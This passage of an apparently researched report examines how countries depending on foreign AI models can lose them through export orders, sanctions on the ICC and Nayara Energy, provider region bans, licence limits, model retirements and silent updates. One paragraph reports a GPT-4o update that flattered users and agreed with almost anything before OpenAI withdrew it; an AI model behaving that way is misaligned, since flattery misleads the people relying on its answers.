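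The intention also matters less to a dependent country than to a diplomat. Christakis himself says that the dependence is real and that one government's decision was enough to remove the models worldwide. Although the Americans had not meant to harm it, a ministry that relied on Fable would have had at most a few hours' warning and no idea how long the outage would last.

The next order could also be more selective. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so it could comply with the directive. If the company can sort its customers this way, an identical order would cut off everyone except Americans. That outage could last longer. In June, the government had a strong reason to settle quickly because, as Rozenshtein notes, a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the whole American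 AI industry. It would feel less pressure if the only customers complaining were abroad.

Some people reasonably suspected that the order was revenge against Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on the military's use of its models. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking skills. Within two weeks, however, officials had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back its next model. Hostility to Anthropic may have made the order harsher, but it does not explain that request.

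### A voluntary review with a threat behind it

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter. The order asks companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before they share them with trusted partners. An earlier version would have allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A classified test determines which models the order covers. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing, so in principle a company can decline.

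OpenAI was the first large company to face the new arrangement after the shutdown, and no formal order was needed. In late June the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners, and the company agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. Both sides considered the model about as capable as Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

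Commerce dropped the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic says it will give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, lend staff to help with testing, provide computing power and report serious bypasses quickly.

In July, a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could make the next AI company come forward. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. His answer makes it difficult to call the process voluntary in the ordinary sense.

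The government also wanted to influence who could use the models before their public release. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been choosing the partners for their own cybersecurity programmes. In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the government would now have to explicitly approve their lists of partners under a new programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official responded that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. This reply, as reported in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, leaves open whether officials approve the partners.

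By September, many American companies wanted to be on the list but didn't know how to join, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. If large companies with lobbyists in Washington were confused, a hospital in Lisbon or a ministry in Nairobi would have found it even harder to work out how.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. The administration had still not released the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The review applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It therefore excludes Chinese open-weight models, which Washington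 probably could not have reviewed before release in any case.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. That seems fair, although a real licensing system would normally publish its criteria and allow appeals. RUSI contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to general-purpose models but sets out their powers in public law. Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency with similarly defined powers. It could review an urgent threat within 72 hours and impose a temporary order, but it would have to publish its reasons within the next 30 days, and courts could overturn its decision.

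Rasser's proposal would mainly help American companies, which could challenge a decision before an American judge. A foreign ministry would probably still have no formal role. But unlike in June, it would know why it had lost a model and when the order was due to expire.

### Whether companies may share models with other governments

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the few foreign bodies that American companies let test their models before release. It helped test Fable's safeguards before the June launch. In September, Anthropic did not give it the next model, Mythos 5.1, which was released only to a group of American organisations. This was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

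The reason became public on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had examined them. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

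The aim was understandable, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is dangerous if attackers get it, and even a close ally might leak it. But the British institute exists partly to find such dangers. While it waited, the British government had to rely on the Americans' judgement of models that British banks and ministries might soon use.

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute can no longer take its access for granted. It has no legal power to make companies share their models, and would need new legislation to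 get one. Even then, a British law might force an American company to disobey one of the two governments.

As of December 2026, American companies may show their unreleased models to Britain's testers with permission from the US administration, which has already withdrawn it once. The position of other governments is less clear. Conner (2026) noted in mid-October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that the framework was still unpublished and that it was uncertain whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If Albania asked OpenAI for an early look at the model that will score its tenders, no public rule would settle whether the company may agree.

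## Sanctions that cut off services: the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy

Sanctions restrict people and organisations, whereas the June order against Anthropic restricted two products. A government lists a person or organisation, and companies under its law must then stop serving them. Two targets listed in 2025 lost Microsoft services. In February the United States listed Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and he lost his work email. In July the European Union listed Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, and Microsoft suspended the company's email and office software.

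### From a name on a list to a closed account

The American sanctions on the court rest on Executive Order 14203, which Trump signed on 6 February 2025, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Sanctioning a person under the order freezes their assets in the United States and bars Americans and American companies from giving them financial, material or technological services. The maximum criminal penalty for violations is twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article on the news site Justice Info. Violators can also face civil fines.

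European law reaches a similar result through a different rule. Nobody under EU jurisdiction may make "funds or economic resources" available to a company on the EU sanctions list. *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) cites European Commission guidance under which labour and services can count as economic resources, so the ban may cover email. It also binds the EU subsidiaries of foreign companies such as Microsoft. Both systems allow exceptions, usually through a licence.

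Companies often withdraw more than the law requires, which lawyers call over-compliance. One cause is vague wording. Zoé Paris, who works for a coalition of organisations that support the court, told Justice Info that she and her colleagues ask themselves daily what "material support" and "providing services" mean. Another cause is that a company risks much more by wrongly continuing a service than by wrongly ending it. In 2022 the Chicago company Relativity agreed to supply the prosecutor's office with software for reviewing evidence, for $2.5 million over five years. The contract was worth about $500,000 a year, half the maximum criminal fine. A lawyer at Relativity who was unsure whether the contract amounted to serving Khan personally could easily have justified ending it.

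Christakis adds that, in practice, a large technology company's staff, servers and software are spread across many countries, so it is hard to guarantee that no European employee ever works on a listed customer's account. The safest course is therefore to suspend the customer everywhere, then look for a lawful way to resume service. Adobe did this in October 2019, when it announced that it would shut off its software in Venezuela to comply with a US order. Within weeks it had talked to the US government, obtained a licence and restored the service.

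Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with a Russian parent, collapsed in April 2022 after the United States and Britain sanctioned the parent. The bank was still solvent and the EU had not sanctioned it, but other banks blocked its accounts and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer support it.

Companies often cut off more services than sanctions require, but they sometimes keep providing them. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, said in early 2026 that the sanctions on individual officials had not stopped American technology companies from working with the court. The Dutch government had been trying to persuade the court's suppliers not to do more than the law required.

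### Who closed Karim Khan's email?

The story became public on 15 May 2025, when the Associated Press published *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025). Court staff told the agency that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. He had also lost the use of his bank accounts in Britain, his home country. Microsoft did not respond to the agency's request for comment.

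After an outcry, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied in June that the company had stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson gave heise online more detail (*Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*), saying that Microsoft and the court had been in touch since February over the steps that ended in "excluding the sanctioned official". Microsoft also spoke of a "disconnection" but, according to Techzine, declined to explain the term. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* reports a different account from Microsoft, that the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton. The court declined to comment.

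Smith's denial and the Associated Press report can both be true. The court was Microsoft's customer, and Khan was one user on the court's account. Microsoft could have removed him, or pressed the court to do it, and still said accurately that it never suspended services to the ICC. The denial also helped the company. When a member of the UK Parliament asked what the affair meant for the government's own use of Microsoft products, ministers answered in July 2025 that it would be inappropriate to comment, since they understood that Microsoft had strongly denied the report. Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025) reproduces the exchange.

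British MPs questioned Microsoft again on 10 February 2026 about the end of Khan's service. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told them that ending it was "the ICC's decision", according to the transcript in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Martin Wrigley, an MP, said that Khan would hardly have chosen to stop using his account, and that Microsoft "had to follow" once the sanctions came. "We did," Milward replied, but he added that the court could switch its own users on and off, as Parliament's IT department could.

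Microsoft later apologised to the committee and asked it to correct the record. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a summary of a report in The Register, links the request to Milward's claim that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to turn off the email. It also reports that Microsoft still maintains that the court made the decisions about user access. The apology makes Milward's testimony poor evidence that the court acted on its own, but it does not prove that Microsoft closed the account.

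Khan lost his account because of the American sanctions, Microsoft and the court discussed the matter beforehand, and the rest of the court kept its service. It is still unclear who disabled the account and how free the court was to refuse.

That gap matters to every other Microsoft customer. The German magazine WirtschaftsWoche reported in 2025 that Microsoft's lawyers had found a way to avoid a repeat. They argue that Microsoft only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide whether a sanctioned employee keeps an account, and Microsoft will not intervene. This would give the decision to the court but leave much of the legal risk with Microsoft, because the US Treasury could still treat a sanctioned person's mailbox as a service to that person. If the Treasury did so, customers could no longer rely on the lawyers' argument.

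### From eleven officials to the whole court

The United States sanctioned four of the court's judges in June 2025, two more judges and both deputy prosecutors in August, and another two judges in December. On 18 August 2026 it added the court's president, Tomoko Akane of Japan, and Abdoulaye Seye, a Senegalese trial lawyer who was standing for election as a judge, bringing the total to thirteen people. Khan has since been removed as prosecutor, and the two deputies running the office for now are both under sanctions, according to No Peace Without Justice's *US Sanctions Against ICC President Tomoko Akane* (2026).

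Companies had a month to end their dealings with Akane and Seye, compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic had been given in June. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers US sanctions, allowed transactions needed to wind down those dealings until 17 September, provided that any money for either of them went into a blocked account (*General License No. 12*, 2026).

No Peace Without Justice, which campaigns for the court, says that banks and service providers around the world routinely close sanctioned officials' accounts, and that relatives with no connection to the court suffer too. It says the banks mainly want to protect their relationships with the American banks that handle their dollar payments. *Microsoft allegedly shared Dutch regulators' emails with US House*, a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel, mentions a Slovenian judge who lost access to Apple,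 Amazon and travel-booking services.

The court's work suffered less than the Associated Press headline of May 2025 suggested. Investigations slowed for a few months while staff worked out what they could safely do, and the court made backup copies of evidence in case Microsoft had to withdraw its services. Thorne thought in early 2026 that the sanctions had complicated the work but not stopped it.

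On 31 October 2025 the court also confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government set up in 2022. Months later it was still using other Microsoft services. In September 2026 it decided to give up every information system owned by a company under US jurisdiction, according to the Russian trade publication CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (2026).

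Finding European replacements was difficult. Ten days later, CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a Dutch provider of cloud services and secure email, had turned down contracts with the court because it too feared American sanctions. ProcoliX is the kind of local supplier that advocates of digital sovereignty recommend.

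On 9 October the United States sanctioned the court as an institution. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us" (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court*). The measures cut the court off from the dollar and from American banks and technology companies, and gave American businesses six months to wind down their dealings with it.

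An exemption issued the same day may have let the court keep most of its software. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), from the Russian state news agency, reports that a Dutch newspaper found a Treasury licence dated 9 October. The licence has no end date and lets American IT companies keep supplying, developing and maintaining enterprise software for the court. The State Department told the newspaper that sanctions often come with exemptions that suit American economic and security interests. But in mid-November Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026), a Finnish report, still described the sanctions as blocking Microsoft's services to the court.

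The report of the licence is the more specific of the two and probably right about what the law permits, but it does not show what Microsoft has chosen to do. Geert-Jan Alexander Knops, a defence lawyer at the court, had said in September that Microsoft had already ended its cooperation. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) took this claim from the Russian agency TASS. Microsoft may therefore have stopped serving the court even though the Treasury would let it continue. If it still serves the court, it depends on a licence that the Treasury can withdraw.

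The EU's blocking statute, which is meant for this situation, can forbid European companies from complying with another country's sanctions. Such a ban would have given ProcoliX a legal reason to accept the work. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the statute the "nuclear option", and at the time of the October sanctions his government was discussing with the Commission how to activate it quickly. Knops doubted that the statute would remove the danger for banks. A European bank might have to choose between a fine at home and losing its access to dollars, and many would find the fine easier to bear.

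### Nayara Energy and the Delhi High Court

Nayara runs a refinery at Vadinar, on India's west coast, that can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. It has about 8% of India's refining capacity and 7% of the country's petrol stations. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the EU listed Nayara in its eighteenth package of sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine, arguing that the company's exports of refined fuel helped Russia earn money from oil.

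Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's Outlook email, Teams and the rest of its Microsoft 365 software. Nayara said it had no warning and could not access its own data. No American or Indian law required the suspension, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). In a statement of 28 July quoted by S&P Global (2025), Nayara blamed Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions. The Indian government said it did not recognise unilateral sanctions.

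Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under India's arbitration law, arguing that Microsoft had broken their contract and asking for an interim order to restore the services. The court formally notified Microsoft of the case. Two days later, before the hearing, Microsoft restored all the services. The judges then closed the petition, told Microsoft to deal with any further problems and left Nayara free to return to court if the services failed again.

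Nayara credited the court with the restoration, and the timing supports that account. But Microsoft said it was also talking to the EU about keeping the service running, and those talks may have given its lawyers the reassurance they needed. Christakis found no public evidence that the EU had ordered either the suspension or the restoration, and no published licence. Because Microsoft restored the service before the hearing, the judges did not have to decide whether EU sanctions can excuse a breach of contract in India. Other Indian companies in this position may be encouraged by Nayara's example, but they will have no ruling to cite from the case.

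It is hard to say how much damage the suspension did. Nayara called the services essential in its petition, but after they were restored it said its business had not been disrupted. The company had bigger problems that month, as shippers and insurers backed away and it reportedly had to refine less oil.

### Why a local court could help in Delhi

| | Khan | Nayara |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the sanctions | The United States | The European Union |
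| Did Microsoft's home government require it to comply? | Yes | No |
| Who lost the service | One user; colleagues kept theirs | A whole company |
| Part played by a local court | None in the reported dispute | The Delhi High Court accepted a petition and notified Microsoft |
| What happened next | Khan moved to a Swiss email provider | Microsoft restored everything within days |

The Delhi court had leverage because Microsoft could obey it without breaking American law. The company's problem was its European staff and subsidiaries, and it could try to keep them away from Nayara's account or get an assurance from Brussels. If a Dutch judge had ordered Microsoft to restore Khan's mailbox, the American government might have treated compliance as a crime. Microsoft might have appealed or paid a penalty in the Netherlands, but the judge could not have counted on it to comply.

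A local court therefore helps a dependent country most when sanctions come from somewhere other than the provider's home country. It is little help to a government that rents American AI and fears US sanctions, but more help to one that fears being caught in a dispute between other countries, as India was.

The cutoff in Khan's case was narrower than in Nayara's. Khan changed his email provider while the court could go on working, because office software is built with a separate account for each employee.

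### What carries over to AI

Khan and Nayara lost email, office software and access to stored files. No published report on either case mentions anyone losing an AI account, and neither do Christakis's descriptions of earlier cut-offs, so applying these cases to AI is an inference.

Legally, there is little difference between cutting off other services and cutting off AI models. The American ban covers technological services of any kind, and access to a model through an API is a service. The same company may supply both. Milward told the British MPs that customers can reach more than 10,000 AI services through Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Azure also hosts the OpenAI models behind Albania's first government chatbot. If sanctions forced Microsoft to close a government's Azure account, any chatbot that relied on it would stop working, along with everything else in the account.

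Sanctions on one official would be harder to confine to that person with an AI assistant than with email. A provider can close a minister's mailbox without touching anyone else's, but a tax ministry's assistant handles everybody's questions through the ministry's single account with the model company. Citizens who ask it about childcare costs have no accounts of their own. If the United States put the minister on its sanctions list, the model company's lawyers would have to decide whether serving the ministry meant serving the minister, and a tendency to over-comply would push them towards closing the account. Every citizen who used the assistant would then lose it.

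Recovery would also differ. Khan's new mailbox did the same job as the old one. A ministry could connect quickly to another company's model, but would have to check again whether the advice was right. However, a company's email system holds years of its records, which is why Nayara's loss of its own data was so serious. A ministry whose assistant only sends questions to a model can keep its records at home. It would lose more if it had paid to fine-tune a closed model, because the provider would keep the fine-tuned model.

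The ICC will probably be the first test. Its prosecutors receive evidence of war crimes from witnesses, campaigners and governments through OTPLink, an online service that has used AI and machine learning since 2023 to help staff sort submissions. OTPLink is part of a larger project that Microsoft helped design and build. Less than three weeks after Trump's order, the legal commentary *Artificial Sanctions* (Opinio Juris, 2025) warned that sanctions could endanger the court's use of such tools.

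The reported Treasury licence covers "enterprise software". Relativity's evidence-review program would seem to qualify, while a general-purpose model reached through an API is less certain to, and OFAC would make the final decision on both. Relativity's five-year contract is due to expire in 2027. If the court keeps to its decision to drop American systems, it will need a European company that can do the same work and, unlike ProcoliX, is willing to take the job.

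## Companies that close regions, change licences and retire models

American AI companies also cut customers off without being told to by a government. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China 15 days' notice that it would close its API to them. According to GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China*, neither Washington nor Beijing had forced the decision. Companies also decide for themselves who may use their weights, how long an old model keeps running and when a current one changes.

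### OpenAI's block on China

OpenAI had never officially served mainland China or Hong Kong. *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* (Lu) reports that the company blocked the ChatGPT website there from the start, but that software in China could often still reach the API, for reasons that remain unclear. On 24 June 2024, OpenAI told developers by email that it would block this traffic from 9 July. *US’ OpenAI to Block Access to Its AI Tools in China* (Shi, 2024) reports that OpenAI supported 188 countries and regions at the time.

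Bloomberg's *OpenAI Taking Steps to Block China’s Access to Its AI Tools* (2024) reported that the reason for the move was unclear. Lu suggests that OpenAI may have worried about Chinese companies training their own models on its answers, or may have expected Washington to regulate access soon.

The block mainly affected people who had built apps on OpenAI's models, and laboratories that used the models' answers as training data, but it also affected people with a much weaker connection to China. The Decoder's *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who received a warning and tried to comply. OpenAI's support staff eventually told the developer that the problem was traffic from China or Hong Kong, about 5% of the total, which apparently came through an app on the hosting network Cloudflare. The developer had a separate API key for each project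 and could not find out which one was responsible. A ministry with several contractors on one account could have the same problem.

Microsoft kept selling the same models. The day after OpenAI's email, Microsoft published a guide for Chinese customers on moving to its own Azure OpenAI service. It told the South China Morning Post that nothing had changed for its customers in Hong Kong, whom it served from data centres elsewhere (*Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong, as OpenAI curbs API access*). "OpenAI makes its own decisions," it added. Lu's explanation is that OpenAI was a young company with no sales quota to meet in China, while Microsoft ran five Azure regions there and expected each to bring in revenue.

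A second seller can help if the model company only stops selling the model directly, as OpenAI did in 2024, but not if the company withdraws it from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

On 17 October 2024 Microsoft told individual developers in mainland China that it would end their access to OpenAI's models through Azure four days later, though businesses could keep theirs, according to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Microsoft cited regulatory requirements, which Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* describes as local. This suggests that the Chinese government was more responsible for this second closure than any American company.

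Chinese companies competed for the customers OpenAI was cutting off. Zhipu offered 150 million free tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). Baidu promised new customers as many tokens as they had been using at OpenAI, and Alibaba offered help with switching, according to Daily Sabah's *Chinese AI firms court OpenAI users as it plans API restrictions*. Many developers did not switch right away. Jiang's *As OpenAI blocks China, developers scramble to keep GPT access through VPNs* reports that seven developers said on the first full day of the block that they were still using OpenAI's models, through resellers or virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location.

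Developers interviewed for Global Times' *OpenAI's cut of China's access to its API service* (2024) generally expected little effect on the domestic industry. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in reporting that view, but the view is plausible because the block did not stop all access and China had about a dozen companies building rival models. A country without its own AI industry would have to turn to another foreign supplier.

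### Anthropic's ownership rule

OpenAI's block depended on where a request came from, but Anthropic also considers who owns the customer. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) bars any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places Anthropic does not serve, such as China. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude's answers to train competing models.

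Anthropic's ban took effect immediately and also covered customers who reached Claude through a cloud company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. At least on paper, this closed the kind of route that Microsoft had left open in 2024.

One product affected was Trae, a programming tool from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Trae is based in Singapore (Chang and Hsiao, *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*). By early November 2025 it had dropped Claude and said it would rely on models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek (KrASIA, *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models*, 2025). ByteDance counted more than 6 million registered Trae users at the end of that year (The Next Web, *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door*). OpenAI and Google are subject to the same American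 law as Anthropic, so if Trae could still use their models, the law did not require Anthropic's rule.

This rule could affect a government that has no dealings with China itself. Suppose a ministry's assistant runs on Claude through a local software contractor, and a Chinese group buys 60% of the contractor. The contractor then loses its right to use Claude, so the ministry loses its assistant. Longer chains of ownership are harder to judge. If the Chinese group owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of the contractor, multiplying the stakes gives it only 36%, but it still controls the contractor. Anthropic's text refers to control as well as the 50% threshold, so the contractor would probably lose access in this case too. A ministry checking the contractor's shareholders could easily miss this.

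American companies have applied Anthropic's terms to their own staff. In June 2026, JPMorgan stopped giving its Hong Kong employees access to Claude because of the wording of its licensing agreement, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026). Goldman Sachs had done the same in April, two months before the US export order, so the order cannot have caused its decision.

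Customers do not always know what the rules are. In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to ban employees of Russian companies even if they worked abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the old and new versions of Anthropic's list of supported regions and found them identical. The ban had existed since the year before. Meduza had also reported in October that some users said they lost their accounts after an identity check showed a Russian passport. As Meduza summarises them, the rules exclude people by location, employer and ownership, but not by citizenship. Anthropic may have treated the passports as a sign that the users were in Russia, but Russians living abroad could not be sure of that.

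Enforcement is patchy. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that companies such as ByteDance were still reaching Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in July 2026 through cloud services, VPNs and subsidiaries in Singapore. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED article from June, reports that resellers known as "transfer stations" buy access abroad and sell it to users inside China. It also reports frequent complaints on Chinese social media about suspensions without warning.

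For a time, Anthropic searched for such users with code hidden in Claude Code that could flag people in China or with links to a Chinese laboratory. An Anthropic employee called it an experiment from March against account abuse and copying, and said better safeguards had since replaced it. Alibaba responded by banning its staff from using Claude Code. Although a start-up can tolerate smuggled access that may fail at any time, a ministry cannot run a public service on it. The ban therefore fully excludes a government that respects contracts, even if other users get around it.

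### Llama's missing European licence

A company that publishes a model's weights can still choose who may use them. In September 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2, which included the first Llama models that could interpret images as well as text. The use policy did not license these models to individuals living in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there, but the text-only models in the same release had no such limit. Meta had said that summer that European regulation was too unpredictable.

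The exclusion expanded with Llama 4 in April 2025, because every model in that family handles images. The Center for a New American Security compared one of these models, Scout, with the Canton of Ticino's translation model. Switzerland is outside the EU, so a software company in Lugano could get a licence for Scout, but a competitor across the border in Como could not. People in Como could still use finished products containing Scout, since the policy exempted end users. It was unclear whether the exclusion applied to public bodies, because the wording mentions only individuals and companies.

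A licence cannot physically stop a model from running. Scout's weights would work as well in Como as in Lugano, and Meta might never find out that a company in Como was using them. But that company would be infringing Meta's rights, and a public buyer that knew this could hardly accept its bid.

Meta can also stop publishing weights. When it launched Muse Spark, the first of its newer Muse models, in April 2026, it did not release the weights. Copies of Llama that people had already downloaded continued to work.

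### GPT-4o's two departures

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. After many users complained, some of them deeply attached to the model's manner, the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days. In late January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and it did so about two weeks later, on 13 February.

Business and education customers had longer, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. They could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are assistants that a customer has set up for a particular job. The models also stayed available through the API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* concerns only a version tuned for chat, whose users had about three months to move. An official who drafted letters in an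 ordinary ChatGPT account therefore had far less time than a ministry that had built its own assistant.

For API customers, the companies publish minimum notice periods:

| What the customer uses | Minimum notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, generally available model | 6 months |
| OpenAI's API, specialised version of such a model | 3 months |
| OpenAI's API, preview model | As little as 2 weeks |
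| OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, generally available | 60 days |
| Anthropic's API, publicly released model | 60 days |

The first two periods come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, which allows a faster shutdown for safety or compliance reasons. The two weeks for previews come from *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a guide on a technology blog. Microsoft's *Model retirements* says that a generally available model on Azure will last at least a year from launch. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warns customers of cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them rather than rely on an email.

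Albania's first government chatbot ran on Azure, so unless AKSHI negotiated better terms, it could count on only 60 days' notice before a model was retired. That is a third of what OpenAI promises its direct customers. In that time the agency would have to choose a replacement, test it in Albanian and perhaps amend a contract. If it needed outside help with the testing, a public tender could take most of the 60 days.

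After a model's retirement date, Anthropic's API returns an error to any request for it. Make, a service for linking software without programming, told customers that automations using Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 would fail after 15 June 2026 (Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*). Anthropic had announced the date in April, well before the export order of 12 June. A customer who had just decided to replace Opus 4 with Fable 5 would have lost both within a week. Sonnet 4 users who moved to the recommended Sonnet 4.6 would have been unaffected.

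*Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces an email listing the company's shutdowns for July 2026, which included several preview speech models that a telephone helpline might use. OpenAI is due to retire more models on 11 December. Private DevOps, a technical services firm, notes that customers had about six months' warning and a named replacement for each model, and considers the change routine for a team that tests its software. It is more worried about forgotten programs that nobody maintains, and governments have many of these.

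Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly for as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first full retirement under this policy, in January 2026, and gives reasons that include research and the possible welfare of the models. If Albania's system ran on Claude, the promise could help someone like the losing bidder there, because the model that scored the bid would still exist. But customers have no right to use preserved weights, so Anthropic would have to agree to run the old model again for the appeal.

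There is very little evidence so far that region closures, licence changes or model retirements have harmed public services in dependent countries. The reported losses affected developers, bank employees and users of programming tools, mostly in or connected with China. No report of these cases names a tax office or hospital elsewhere that lost a service as a result. This may partly be because governments have not used these models for long, and ministries have little reason to announce a chatbot's temporary failure.

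### Updates that keep the old name

Software can usually request either a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, or a general name that the provider points to the current version. As Private DevOps explains, requests for a fixed version eventually fail with an error message. A general name avoids that error, but the provider can then change the model without the ministry noticing.

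The best-known study of such changes, though now old, is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that a change in behaviour is different from a loss of ability. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted this as failure even when the code was sound. They were right about what the test measured, but the change would still have broken a ministry's service if its software expected plain code.

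More recent evidence comes mainly from the companies, after users complained. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company withdrew the update within days. It later said that the update had done well in automated tests and user trials, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

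Even a fixed version of a model can get worse, because the provider also controls the machines that run it. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's systems degraded Claude's answers, although the models themselves had not changed. At the worst point, one bug sent 16% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different kind of work. Anthropic admitted that its own tests had missed the problems users were reporting. In April 2026, it traced part of a decline in Claude Code to a new line in the system prompt, meant to make answers shorter. The line had passed weeks of testing, but one test in a wider set later showed a 3% drop.

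Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. These problems became known because large numbers of people, many of them programmers writing in English, complained at the same time. Far fewer people could notice if a model got worse only in Albanian, so a government that wants to know has to test the model itself.

### Testing for a three-point fall

Suppose a health ministry rents a model that tells callers whether their symptoms need a doctor. The ministry regularly tests the model on the same 1,000 past cases, using answers its own doctors have agreed on. The model gets 920 right before an update and 890 afterwards. It may have become worse at this kind of question, or the drop on these particular cases may be due to chance.

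The simplest check treats the two results as separate samples of 1,000 cases each. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is then

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or 1.3 percentage points. The fall of 3 points is 2.3 times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which leaves the ministry unsure whether it has a trivial problem or a serious one.

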